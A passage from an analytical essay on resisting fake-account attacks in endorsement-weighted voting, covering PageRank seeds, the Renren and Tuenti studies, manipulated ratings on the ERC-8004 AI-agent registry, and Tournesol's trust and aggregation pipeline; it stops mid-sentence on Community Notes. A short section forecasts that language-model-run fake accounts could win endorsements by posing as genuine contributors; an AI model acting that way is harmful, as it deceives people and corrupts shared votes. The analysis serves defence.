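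Suppose that 1,000 people all endorse one another and each has a reference score of 0.001. If Ann is the only seed and a = 0.2, she scores about 0.2006 and everyone else scores about 0.0008. Ann has 200 times her reference score only because the walk keeps returning to her. If Bea is the only seed instead, her score and Ann's are swapped.

The remedy is to calculate a score from each seed separately, take every account's lowest score and rescale these to add up to 1. Everyone's lowest score, including Ann's, is 0.0008, so they all have 0.001 after rescaling and the distortion is gone. Farach-Colton and colleagues say that Google used this version of PageRank. They also prove that the result is itself a PageRank score with the same restart probability, so taking the minimum amounts to spreading the restarts more sensibly. The median of the scores doesn't have this property.

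For k seeds drawn at random in proportion to any PageRank score, they prove that the distortion is at most

1 + 210aδT log₂ n

with a probability of at least 1 − n/4ᵏ. Here T is the number of steps that a walk needs to roughly forget its starting point, and δ sets the threshold for tiny scores at 1/n^δ. The theorem applies only if the part after the 1 is no greater than 1. Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*, give the matching result for protection, which is that the spam resistance is at least a/3k on networks that mix fast enough.

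These guarantees are strong for enormous networks but weak for ordinary ones. With a million accounts, T = 20 and δ = 1, fourteen seeds give a better than 99% chance of low distortion, but *a* can be no larger than about 1/84,000. The guaranteed spam resistance is then about one in 3.5 million. For an attacker who paid the average price of a single account, one millionth, the limit would be 3.5 times the total score, so the theorem wouldn't constrain them. With a billion accounts and T = 30, the same calculation limits the attacker to about 1% of the total score. The constants come from a worst-case proof, so the method may do much better in practice, but a forum with a few thousand members can't rely on the theorem.

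Taking the minimum also gives every seed a veto. Suppose one seed secretly belongs to the attacker and endorses only fakes. Every honest account scores zero from that seed, so its minimum is zero. If the other seeds give the fakes even 2% through attack edges, only the fakes and the dishonest seed have a positive minimum, and rescaling gives them the entire score. Adding seeds therefore improves accuracy only if all of them are honest.

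### Comparing the methods

The table leaves out LipschiTrust, which the video-rating site Tournesol uses. All the methods in the table need honest seeds, except SybilGuard and SybilLimit, which need the account doing the judging to be honest.

| Method | What it limits | What else it assumes | What honest accounts lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advogato | Fakes recognised, by the capacity of members who certify attackers | Few mistakes near the seeds | Many get no recognition |
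| SumUp | False votes on one item, to about one per attack edge | Few attack edges near the collector | Some votes, including those of people nobody endorses |
| AgentValve | Money at risk at one time, to the capacity of the attack edges | Buyers notice and report bad work | Payments that lack a chain with enough capacity |
| SybilGuard | Fakes accepted, to about √n log n per attack edge | Fast mixing, few attack edges | Isolated groups may face rejection |
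| SybilLimit | Fakes accepted, to about log n per attack edge | Fast mixing, few attack edges | Isolated groups may face rejection |
| SybilRank | Fakes ranked among honest accounts, to about log n per attack edge | Fast mixing, few attack edges | Groups without a seed rank low |
| MeritRank | Score from fakes, relative to score from real work | Fakes depend on few intermediaries | Distant members and those with one sponsor lose score |
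| Minimum over seeds | Score gained for each unit spent on capturing accounts | Fast mixing, protection for important accounts | Little, if restarts are rare |

The limits per attack edge determine how many endorsements an attacker needs to change the result of a vote. In the Chatbot Arena simulation described earlier, 696 false votes moved a model from second place to first. If the site had counted votes with SumUp, the attacker would have needed about 700 attack edges. If it had used a list of accepted voters that let in 20 fakes per edge, the attacker would have needed only 35. At $5 per endorsement, the attack would cost about $3,500 with SumUp and $175 with the list.

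## What has happened in networks open to fake accounts?

The limits in the previous section protect a vote only if honest people rarely endorse fake accounts. The best evidence on this comes from social networks, whose operators can see both the friendships between accounts and which accounts they later ban. Accepting a friend request takes less thought than vouching for someone's judgment, so their figures probably overstate how easily a fake account would get endorsed.

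### Fakes with real friends on Renren

Renren was China's largest social network in 2011, with 120 million users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) used the company's records to study fake accounts there in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*. They first compared 1,000 fake accounts with 1,000 real ones, all of which volunteers had checked by hand. People accepted 26% of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% of those from real users.

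The fakes made up for the refusals by sending far more requests. A limit of 40 requests an hour would have caught about 70% of the fakes and no real users. The fakes usually posed as attractive strangers (77% claimed to be women, compared with 47% of all users) and approached popular people, who tend to be less careful about whom they accept.

The researchers then mapped the friendships of 667,723 fakes that Renren had banned. SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SumUp are all built on the assumption that fakes have many links to one another and few to real people. About 80% of Renren's banned fakes had no links to other fakes. The largest connected group among the rest had 63,541 members, with 134,941 links to one another and 9.8 million to real users, or about 155 attack edges per fake. Every other group also had more links to real users than among its own members.

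The proofs still hold, but their limits are useless on a network like Renren. A rule that allows about one false vote per attack edge would let all 63,541 fake accounts vote, because each has 155 attack edges and needs only one. A rule that accepts 20 fake accounts per edge would be even looser.

The few links between fakes seem to have been accidental. Attackers who wanted their accounts to support one another would probably have linked them before approaching real users, but in a sample of 1,000 fakes from the largest group, the links to other fakes appeared at random points in each account's life. Yang and colleagues trace these links to the software that attackers used to find popular users. A successful fake becomes popular itself, so the software sometimes targets one, and fakes accept almost every request they receive.

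The sample is biased because it contains only fakes that Renren caught. The detector that found about 100,000 of them flagged accounts whose friends mostly didn't know one another, so it would tend to miss fakes in tight groups. Renren found the other 560,000 by older methods, which makes it less likely that this bias explains the whole result.

Attack edges were also very unevenly spread. One group of 631 fakes had just over a million links to 21,014 people, or about 50 fake friends per person. A small number of careless members can therefore supply a large share of the attack edges.

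### SybilRank's two tests at Tuenti

SybilRank, which ranks accounts by the trust they receive from short random walks, did much better in its first large test. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes the test on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, using data on 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships from August 2011. The researchers divided the network into 595 communities, inspected four accounts in each and used the genuine ones as seeds. They also cut links from accounts with an extremely large number of friends and set aside very new members, who would have scored badly because they had few friends.

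The researchers then inspected 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000, starting at the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Above that point, the share of fakes dropped to about 50% and then to 10%. About 5% of the accounts that users reported to Tuenti were fake. The researchers estimate that staff would need 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes with SybilRank and about 10,300 hours through user reports.

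The sharp drop matters more for voting than for inspection. A site deciding which accounts to inspect first benefits from the list even if it misses many fakes. In a weighted vote, fakes with high scores matter most, and these had befriended many real people. Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential, so the share that SybilRank missed is not public.

Tuenti, unlike Renren, also required new members to have an invitation. This helped because every fake began with at least one link, to whoever had invited it. Cao and colleagues found that Tuenti's fakes were densely connected to one another, consistent with the theory. An endorsement network that requires an existing member to admit each newcomer might therefore be easier to defend than one with open registration.

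*Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) reports a less encouraging second test, run on Tuenti's active users in February 2014. Only 43% of the 20,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake. Many of the fakes that ranked higher had over 300 friends, and one had 539, while the average user had 254. The result is not directly comparable with that of the 2012 test, which included dormant accounts and trimmed the links of accounts with more than 800 friends. That trimming removed the difficulty posed by some of the most successful fakes.

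### Discounting people who accept anyone

Íntegro, the system that Boshmaf and colleagues were testing, starts from the people who befriend fakes. It works in three steps:

1. A program learns from past friend requests which real users tend to accept fakes, using details such as their number of friends and how recently they updated their profile.
2. It gives a low weight to every friendship of a user who seems likely to accept one.
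3. A short random walk then spreads trust from the seeds, as in SybilRank, but follows low-weight friendships less often.

At Tuenti, 95% of the lowest 20,000 accounts in Íntegro's ranking were fake. Íntegro's first step predicts which users accept fakes, and this prediction didn't have to be very accurate. Given one user who had accepted a fake and one who had refused, it picked out the one who had accepted 76% of the time. Attackers also find the prediction hard to interfere with, because it relies on the profiles of the people they approach, which they don't control.

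An endorsement system could copy this by discounting endorsements from members who give them too freely. This would disadvantage sociable people and the newcomers who depend on their support. Íntegro's predictor also used gender, which might be acceptable when deciding whom to inspect but would be hard to justify when deciding whose vote counts.

SybilRank and Íntegro also require mutual friendships, whereas an endorsement is a one-way link. Boshmaf and colleagues warn that short random walks are unsuitable for ranking users in networks with such links. Tuenti's results are therefore better evidence of how people treat fake accounts than of how well an endorsement score would cope with them.

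Facebook users accepted fakes too. In a set of 8,888 users who received friend requests from fake strangers, 32.4% accepted. Boshmaf and colleagues also cite a market where attackers could buy connections to 1,000 users for $26 or less, or at most 2.6 cents per link. At that price, the 700 attack edges in the earlier SumUp example would cost about $18 instead of $3,500. Endorsements from careful reviewers would surely cost more, but anyone relying on their price as a defense needs to know how much more.

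Refused friend requests may be as useful as accepted ones for detecting fake accounts. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook detector that uses differences in how people respond to requests from fake and real users. It performed well even on new accounts that had sent only a few requests. An endorsement network normally records who vouched for an account but not who declined to, so it lacks this evidence.

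### Why honest outsiders look like fakes

Cao and colleagues put seeds in every community because earlier methods ranked accounts in the trusted account's own community above those outside it. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) had identified this weakness by comparing SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and SybilInfer, which estimates the probability that each account is fake. On an artificial network of two groups with 256 members each, all four methods put nearly the same 256 accounts at the top, those in the trusted account's group, but agreed very little about the order within either group.

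The researchers then measured how this affects accuracy. They repeatedly rearranged the links among 512 honest accounts, keeping the number of links constant, until only five joined the two halves of the network. At each stage, they attached 256 fakes through 40 randomly placed links. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random honest account above a random fake. As the halves separated, this chance fell close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

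About 20 of the 40 attack edges land in the trusted account's half, which has only five links to the other honest half, so the fakes are better connected to the trusted account than half of the honest people are. The same pattern appeared in eight real networks, including Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorship. The more strongly a network divided into groups, the less accurately the methods worked (correlation −0.81). Attackers could do even better by choosing where to place their links.

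*SoK* (Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, 2013) explained these defenses through the theory of random walks and identified a community detection method with provable guarantees. In its simulations on a real network, existing defenses did badly against fakes like Renren's, which average more than one link each to honest people.

### An open registry for rating AI agents

ERC-8004, a standard for listing and rating AI agents on a blockchain, is much closer to human feedback than a friendship network is, because its accounts give ratings. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Anyone can list an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its registered owner and operators. Reviewers don't have to show that they have used the agent.

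In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every listing and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, covering 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. They flagged reviewers whose accounts appeared to share a source of money, then recalculated the scores without them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
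| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Many of the ratings cannot be based on anyone's use of a working service. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents (41%) had no link to a file describing what they do.

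Among Ethereum agents that also had unflagged ratings, the ratings flagged as coordinated raised the score by a median of 11 points. They lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Some of these accounts may belong to automated checking services that report honest results, but a service that rates through 20 accounts still gets 20 times the influence of a person with one.

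### Why a score costs less than a cent

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number up to 10³⁸. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 prevents this but doesn't make manipulation expensive. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings needed to lift it to 90 is

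k = ⌈n(90 − m)/(100 − 90)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. An agent with four ratings and an average of 85 needs ⌈4 × 5/10⌉ = 2. For the median agent on each blockchain, k was 1, so the cost in the table is just the fee for submitting one rating. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed no more than five.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of the attack with the money at stake. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, 259 times that cost. The ratio is alarming, but such a small sum would give few people a reason to commit fraud. The attack would cost more if agents had more ratings, since k grows in proportion to n.

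The researchers recommend using a median or a trimmed average instead, and limiting each reviewer's contribution. These changes would stop extreme values and repeated ratings from one account, but not an attacker with several accounts.

### Tracing reviewers to a shared funder

An account on these blockchains normally needs currency to pay its first fee, and the public ledger shows where that currency came from. Xiong and colleagues recorded the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on back to a root. They treated reviewers with the same root as a possible coordinated group, and merged groups when one account had funded reviewers on different blockchains. They ignored funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) because many unrelated people use the same ones.

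The same objection applies to some ordinary accounts. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of customers from one account, so two strangers who withdrew money there could look like one operator. So could employees paid by the same employer, or new users whom an app gave some currency to get started. Tracing funds back several steps makes such coincidences more likely. The percentages in the table measure shared funding, and Xiong and colleagues give no false-positive rate, so the share of reviewers who were fake could be considerably lower.

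The method can also miss fakes. On Base, the researchers traced 80 reviewer accounts to one operator who had funded them through a smart contract, which the main test ignores. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. An attacker who knows about the test can also avoid using a common funder.

The behavior of the largest groups is stronger evidence than the funding alone. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. This group produced about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, so the finding that coordinated accounts dominate there would hold even if there were many false positives elsewhere. On Ethereum, a group of nine reviewers gave three agents 90 ratings, nearly all of them 100. The main figure for Ethereum depends more on the funding test, because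 no group that the study describes there comes close to dominating the ratings.

### Why proofs of payment didn't help

Reviewers can attach evidence that they paid for an agent's work, but at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the 770 ratings that included a claim of payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. On Ethereum, they flagged all 40 ratings with either kind of evidence.

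The proof of payment is an entry in a file that the reviewer writes, and the registry doesn't check it against the ledger, so the reviewer can enter anything. Some of the claims on Base referred to real payments. Of 669 ratings with a payment number, 668 led to the same escrow account, which holds customers' money until a job is done. Because all the agents on that service share the account, the payment doesn't show which of them the customer hired.

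The 92.6% figures could also match because a platform had funded the accounts of its genuine customers, which the test would flag whether or not they had paid. The case against the proofs therefore rests mainly on the missing check. A check would help, but even a verified payment to the right agent wouldn't prove the rating was independent, since an owner can pay their own agent through a second account and lose only the fees.

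Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments that reviewers hadn't mentioned. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of transfer that customers use to pay agents there, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The other reviewers might have used free agents or paid in some other way, but nothing on the ledger supports their ratings.

### What an endorsement layer would face

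ERC-8004 doesn't weight reviewers by endorsement. Under its specification, anyone who requests a summary must choose which reviewers to count, because an unfiltered average is open to fake accounts. Other services are supposed to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but the study found that these services didn't yet exist. The registry therefore shows what happens to open ratings without endorsement weights, but it isn't direct evidence of how well such weights would work.

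If its seed accounts had been honest, a score like EigenTrust would probably have given no weight to the 80 single-use accounts on Base.

The harder problem is the shortage of unflagged reviewers. If the flags are correct, about 164 remain on Ethereum, 31 on BNB Smart Chain and 289 on Base, for more than 34,000 rated agents. Weighting can remove false ratings but can't add honest ones, so most agents on Base would have no score. The remaining reviewers would also become valuable targets. If the 31 on BNB Smart Chain shared the voting weight equally, each would hold about 3% of it, and an attacker could gain more by winning over one of them than by opening any number of new accounts.

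### AI-run accounts

The fake accounts measured on Renren, Tuenti and Facebook relied on photographs and mass requests. The ERC-8004 figures show that automated accounts can produce most of the ratings in an open system, but those accounts didn't need to win anyone's trust. None of these studies tested whether an account run by a language model gains more friends or endorsements than an older kind of fake.

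There are good reasons to expect that it would. Such an account can answer questions, remember earlier conversations and contribute to a forum for months, which is how people usually earn endorsements there. It could also send a few well-chosen friend requests and have most of them accepted, avoiding the high number of requests and refusals that exposed Renren's fake accounts. This is still a forecast, and the size of the effect matters.

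Renren's figures allow a rough estimate of how much voting weight fakes could gain if people accepted them as often as real users. Their acceptance rate would rise from 26% to 79%, about three times as high. In the earlier EigenTrust example, fakes with 5% of honest members' endorsement held about 17% of the voting weight. Tripling that endorsement would raise their share to 37.5%, and they would then need the support of only a fifth of the honest weight to win a vote.

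## How does Tournesol weight its contributors?

Tournesol is a website, run by a Swiss association, where people compare YouTube videos to decide which deserve a wide audience. Unlike the ERC-8004 registry, it weights its contributors by endorsement. Since September 2023 it has run Solidago, an open-source program that turns vouches and comparisons into public scores.

A contributor sees two videos and moves a slider towards the one that should be recommended more widely. Nine optional questions cover qualities such as reliability and clarity. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, explain that they chose comparisons because people use ordinary rating scales differently and may overuse the extremes. A later paper with the same short title, *Tournesol* (2022), which its developers revised in 2024, describes Solidago's six steps:

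1. Give every account a trust score between 0 and 1.
2. Turn trust into a voting weight for each video that the account has rated.
3. Estimate each contributor's own scores from their comparisons.
4. Put all the contributors' scores on a common scale.
5. Combine them into one score per video.
6. Convert that score to a scale from −100 to 100.

### Seeds and vouches

Tournesol's seed accounts belong to people who have confirmed an email address at a trusted domain. The operators keep the list of trusted domains by hand and accept a domain if it seems unlikely that anyone could create many fake accounts there. Hoang and colleagues give EPFL (a Swiss university), the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders as examples. Gmail and personal domains don't qualify, because anyone can create any number of addresses there.

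Other people need vouches. Hoang and colleagues define a vouch as confirmation that a human uses the account and has no other account on the site, not as an endorsement of the person's taste in videos. These facts are easier to judge than wisdom or expertise, and vouching only for them avoids some of the problems with passing trust along a chain. But a real person can still vouch carelessly, and their vouches carry weight too.

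In the 2021 design, an account became certified once it had collected a set amount of vouching. Solidago replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a score called LipschiTrust.

### How LipschiTrust spreads trust

The name refers to a Lipschitz condition, a mathematical limit on how much a result can change when its inputs change. An account's trust is

T_u = min(1, P_u + 0.8 × Σ_v T_v/(5 + n_v))

The sum covers every account v that vouches for account u, and n_v is the number of vouches v has given. P_u is the account's starting trust, which is zero unless the account is a seed. The 2022 paper sets a seed's starting trust at 1 in its text, but the default is 0.8 in *Trust propagation*, a page of Tournesol's software documentation. Vouches from others can raise a seed's trust from 0.8 to the maximum of 1.

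Each vouch carries 1/(5 + n_v) of the voucher's trust, where n_v is the number of people they have vouched for, and the recipient receives 80% of that share. The 5 acts like five extra vouches for an account that passes no trust on. It makes people less reluctant to vouch for a second person, because doing so lowers the share carried by the first vouch only from a sixth to a seventh. Under EigenTrust, a second endorsement halves the value of the first.

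The drawback is that trust fades quickly. If Ada is a seed with a trust of 0.8 and vouches only for Ben, he gets 0.8 × 0.8/6, or about 0.107. If Ben vouches only for Cleo, she gets 0.014. Someone without a trusted address would need vouches from sixteen people with Ada's trust, each vouching for five people, to reach a trust of 1.

The same calculation applies to fake accounts. If a seed with a trust of 1 vouches for ten fakes, each gets 0.8/15, or about 0.053. If the seed's trust were 0.8, each would get about 0.043. With the fully trusted seed, the ten fakes start with a total of 0.53. If each then vouches for the other nine, the total rises to about 1.10. Adding more fakes that all vouch for one another would bring the total close to 2.67, but never above it.

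The limit comes from the 80% rule. Whatever trust enters a group of fakes, at most 80% of it survives the next step, then 64%, then 51%, and the whole series adds up to five times the original amount. The same reasoning gives the theorem in the 2022 paper, which is that one user's vouches can change the total trust on the site by at most four times that user's own trust:

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4

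A fully trusted seed that vouched for 1,000 fake accounts, all of which vouched for one another, would create about 3.9 units of trust, close to this maximum.

Small rings of fake accounts gain much less under Tournesol than under EigenTrust, where a fake nearly tripled its score by exchanging endorsements with a partner. If a fully trusted seed vouches for one fake, the fake's trust score is 0.133. Exchanging vouches with a second fake raises it only to 0.136, because each fake passes on a sixth of its trust.

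EigenTrust divides a fixed total of trust, so any trust a fake account gains comes from other accounts. LipschiTrust has no fixed total, and a new member lowers someone else's trust only if the same person vouches for both. The theorem therefore limits the amount of trust a careless user can create, but the fake accounts' share of all trust also depends on how much honest people have.

### Weight for people nobody has vouched for

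If voting weight equalled trust, most visitors would have no influence on scores, because they have neither a trusted email address nor a vouch. Hoang and colleagues considered such exclusion perhaps the more serious fault of email checks. Newcomers would have little reason to contribute, and a video rated only by them would have no score.

Solidago therefore gives each video an allowance of extra weight:

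allowance = 2 + 0.1 × (total trust of the people who rated the video)

The program uses this allowance to raise the least trusted raters to a common minimum weight, which can't exceed 1. If twenty fully trusted people have rated a video, the allowance is 4. Four untrusted newcomers would then each get a weight of 1, the same as a fully trusted rater. Forty would get 0.1 each, and 4,000 would get 0.001 each.

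Vouches matter most when many accounts rate the same video. Ben's trust of 0.107 makes no difference if only a few newcomers rate it, because the allowance gives them all full weight. If 400 fake accounts join, the minimum weight falls to about 0.01, and Ben counts about ten times as much as each of them.

The allowance caps the combined weight of fake accounts that have no vouches, however many there are. But their share of the total weight on a video depends heavily on how many trusted people have rated it. The table covers the case where fakes take the whole allowance and all honest raters have a trust of 1.

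| Fully trusted honest raters | Allowance | Fakes' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 100 | 12.0 | 11% |

Three fakes, at 0.7 each, can use up the allowance of 2.1. They need no attack edges, so the cut argument from the flow-based schemes gives no protection here. The fakes hold a majority of the weight whenever the honest raters' total trust is below about 2.2. On heavily rated videos their share approaches 9%, because the fixed 2 units become negligible and the allowance is then about a tenth of the honest raters' total trust.

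Vouches give fakes more weight. With the same twenty fully trusted raters, if one careless seed vouches for ten fakes and the group reaches the maximum of 2.67 units of trust, the allowance rises to about 4.27. The fakes then have about 6.9 units altogether, or 26% of the weight instead of 17%.

Solidago also halves the weight of a private rating. Outsiders can download and inspect public comparisons, which makes coordinated voting easier to spot. Hoang and colleagues introduced private ratings because social or political pressure can make it dangerous to publish some judgments. An attacker can avoid the penalty by rating in public, but the honest people whom private ratings were meant to protect may be unable to.

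### Individual scores on a common scale

The third step works on one contributor at a time. It uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that accepts slider positions as well as wins and losses. If the slider runs from −1 to 1 and z is the gap between a contributor's scores for two videos, the model expects a position of

(e^z + e^−z)/(e^z − e^−z) − 1/z

A gap of 1 predicts a position of 0.31, and a gap of 5 predicts 0.80. The program finds the scores that best fit all of the person's comparisons, but pulls a video's score towards zero when there is little evidence about it.

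Tournesol computes a separate set of scores for each contributor, which limits the influence an account can gain by making many comparisons. Even after a thousand comparisons, an account's scores enter the final result with a weight of at most 1 per video, whereas a thousand votes from one account on Chatbot Arena would count as a thousand votes. Making more comparisons on Tournesol still lets an account rate more videos and express stronger opinions.

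The fourth step makes these personal scores comparable. Suppose Ada scores three videos 1, 2 and 3, while Ben scores them 10, 20 and 30. They agree on the order, but Ben's numbers are ten times as spread out. The program compares the gaps between scores on videos that both people have rated, then stretches or shrinks their scales to match. By default, at most 100 sufficiently active contributors serve as references for this scaling, according to Tournesol's *Pipeline*. The program also shifts the scores so that about 15% fall below zero.

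A fake account that joined the reference group could distort other people's scales and so affect videos it had never rated. The scaling step therefore limits each contributor's influence, using the same kind of bound as the final average.

### A low quantile instead of a median

By default, Solidago combines the scores using the 0.2-quantile instead of a weighted median. This is roughly the score with a fifth of the voting weight below it and four fifths above. It favours videos that few people dislike. If 70% of the weight rates a video at 1 and 30% rates it at −1, the median is 1 but the 0.2-quantile is −1. The 2022 paper examines this effect on polarising videos. Any group with more than a fifth of the weight can hold a score down, whether its members are sincere users or fake accounts.

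Fakes therefore need much more weight to promote a bad video than to bury a good one. Suppose twenty fully trusted people have rated a video, and fakes hold the allowed weight of 4. Without the fakes, the quantile falls at about the fourth-lowest honest score. It rises only to the fifth-lowest if the fakes all give the top score, but drops to the lowest if they all give the bottom score.

The difference is larger on videos with few ratings. When one fully trusted person has rated a video, the fake accounts hold 68% of the weight and that person holds 32%. Because 32% is more than a fifth, the quantile stays at that person's score if they dislike the video, however much the fake accounts praise it. The fake accounts need only a fifth of the weight to pull a video's score down, and the allowance gives them that whenever the honest raters' total trust is below about 13.

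### How far the score can move

A second protection limits the damage in both directions. The program pulls every video's score towards zero, as if a spring held it there, and each rater can pull against the spring with a force no greater than their voting weight. An extreme opinion doesn't pull harder than a moderate one on the same side. The 2022 paper proves that adding raters changes the combined score by at most

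0.1 × their total voting weight

The last step turns this raw score x into a displayed score of 100x/√(1 + x²). Two raters with full weight can raise x to at most 0.2, which gives a displayed score of 19.6. Tournesol's threshold for recommending a video is 20, so two people can't get a video recommended by themselves. If only untrusted accounts have rated a video, their total weight is 2, so even a thousand fake accounts can't get it recommended.

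But the margin is tiny. A fake with a trust of 0.043, like each of the ten a seed vouched for earlier, raises the possible total to about 2.05 and the ceiling to 20.05. All ten together raise the ceiling to 24, even before they vouch for one another. These are upper limits, and the low quantile probably makes them hard to reach from below. But once an honest seed has made one mistake, the threshold no longer rules out the attack.

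Suppressing a video is easier. Suppose three fully trusted people praise an obscure video, which can give it a raw score of up to 0.3 and a displayed score of 28.7. The fakes have an allowance of 2.3 and can lower the raw score by up to 0.23. The robust aggregation keeps them from driving the score far below zero, but the video's displayed score would still fall to 7, which is too low for it to be recommended.

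In raw points, the bound is looser for popular videos, because the permitted shift grows with the number of trusted raters, from 0.21 with one to 0.4 with twenty. In practice, twenty people who broadly agree will hold the quantile near their own scores. With only one or two honest raters, most of the protection comes from the spring, which limits errors by keeping the score close to zero for honest and dishonest raters alike.

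The proof also treats everyone else's voting weight as fixed, but fakes can reduce it. Suppose only two people, both honest newcomers, have rated a video. Each has a weight of 1, and together they can move its raw score by up to 0.2. If 198 fakes then rate the video, all 200 accounts share the allowance of 2, so the newcomers' combined weight falls to 0.02 and the fakes get 1.98. The fakes can remove almost all of the newcomers' effect and move the score nearly 0.2 in the other direction, a total change of almost 0.4.

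Bounds on separate steps don't add up to a bound on the whole pipeline, because an attacker can use several steps at once. Changes in trust alter the voting weights, and changes in the common scale alter the scores that the final step combines. The 2022 paper's original title included the phrase "Security Guarantees", but the pipeline has no end-to-end guarantee, as stated in the revised version.

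### Tests and deployment

The developers tested the pipeline on artificial data with 30 users and 50 items, repeating the simulation 100 times. They assumed that all the seeds were trustworthy and that untrustworthy users vouched only for one another. This test can show whether the steps work together when some contributors are unreliable. It provides little evidence about how the pipeline would handle an attacker with thousands of accounts, and none about one who gets hold of a trusted email address.

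The simulation also used a median-type average instead of the current default, the 0.2-quantile. Fakes usually need less weight to pull down the 0.2-quantile than to pull down a median. A useful further test would use the current settings and have fakes try both to raise and to lower scores, on videos with different numbers of trusted raters.

*Tournesol* reports that by September 2024 the site had more than 10,000 active users, who had made 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video had appeared in about eleven. The number of people who had rated a video must usually have been smaller, since one person often compares the same video several times and popular videos raise the average. Many videos were therefore probably in the range where the allowance gives fake accounts more than a fifth of the weight, and some in the range where it gives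 them a majority.

These figures show that the program can run on a working site, but they don't measure its resistance to attack. Nobody has established independently which of the 10,000 users were separate people or what the correct scores were. The Renren and Tuenti studies could at least compare their methods with accounts that staff had inspected.

In mid-2026, the software's documented defaults were still a trust of 0.8 for seeds, a fixed allowance of 2 plus a tenth of the trusted total, and the 0.2-quantile, though the live site could override them. The site seems to have remained small. Its Firefox extension, which adds Tournesol recommendations to YouTube's home page, had 1,707 users in May 2026, though this excludes people who use other browsers or visit the site directly.

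Apparently no one has published an account of a successful fake-account attack on Tournesol. That is weak evidence of security, because Tournesol's small audience offers attackers little reward. A company that would pay to top Chatbot Arena has much less to gain from a place in Tournesol's recommendations. Outsiders could use the public data to help detect a clumsy attack, but they would have more trouble detecting a few accounts that rated plausibly while lowering the scores of a handful of obscure videos.

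### Are email domains good seeds?

An email address at a university or public body is easy to check and is a fairly good sign of a separate person. The institution has usually checked who its staff and students are, and an outsider can't easily open an address there. Tournesol uses those checks without collecting identity documents. In Douceur's terms, it relies on many small authorities instead of one central one.

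Those authorities never agreed to guarantee one address per person, though. Someone may have one address at a university and another at a hospital, or an institution may allow several names for one mailbox. A person with such duplicates would usually get two or three seed accounts, which matters for a video with few ratings but not for a popular one.

A dishonest administrator or a hacker who gains control of the mail system is a greater danger. Hoang and colleagues recognised both risks and called email checks "highly imperfect". LipschiTrust doesn't limit this damage, because its theorem covers one user's vouches and doesn't cap the number of seeds a domain can create. Twenty-five false addresses would have 20 units of trust before any vouching, as much as twenty fully trusted people. With enough untrusted fakes to take up the allowance as well, they would outvote those twenty people by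 26 units to 20. If the false seeds also vouched for many fakes, their total trust could approach 100.

Limiting the total starting trust from any one domain would close much of this gap. With a limit of 10 units, a captured domain could create at most 50 units, including trust from later vouches, however many addresses it issued. The limit would disadvantage large institutions, because a university with 500 honest contributors would get no more starting trust than an office with thirteen. The operators could set higher limits for larger organisations, but they would then have to judge how well each one protected its mail system.

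The choice of seeds also affects whose opinions count. People at universities, international agencies and journalists' organisations are seeds and start with a trust of 0.8, while an equally careful viewer with a Gmail address starts with none. Seeds can pass trust to people they know by vouching for them, but even if a seed vouches for only one person, that person receives only about a tenth of the seed's trust. On a video with twenty fully trusted raters, 400 honest outsiders without vouches would share 4 units of weight, the same as 400 fake accounts.

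## Does requiring agreement between opposing groups help?

On Tournesol, twenty fully trusted people who always agree have as much weight as twenty who rarely do. A bridging rule instead counts support for an item only to the extent that it comes from people who usually disagree. Members of a group who endorse one another usually vote alike, so bridging could limit the group's influence even when it has a high endorsement score.

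Researchers have studied this requirement most closely in Community Notes, a program on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters with different views find it helpful. Meta has adopted X's algorithm, and TikTok and YouTube run similar programs. X publishes the algorithm's code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, which helps both researchers and attackers.

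### How the model explains away one-sided support

The program records the three possible ratings as 1, ½ and 0. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the core model, which predicts each rating as a sum:

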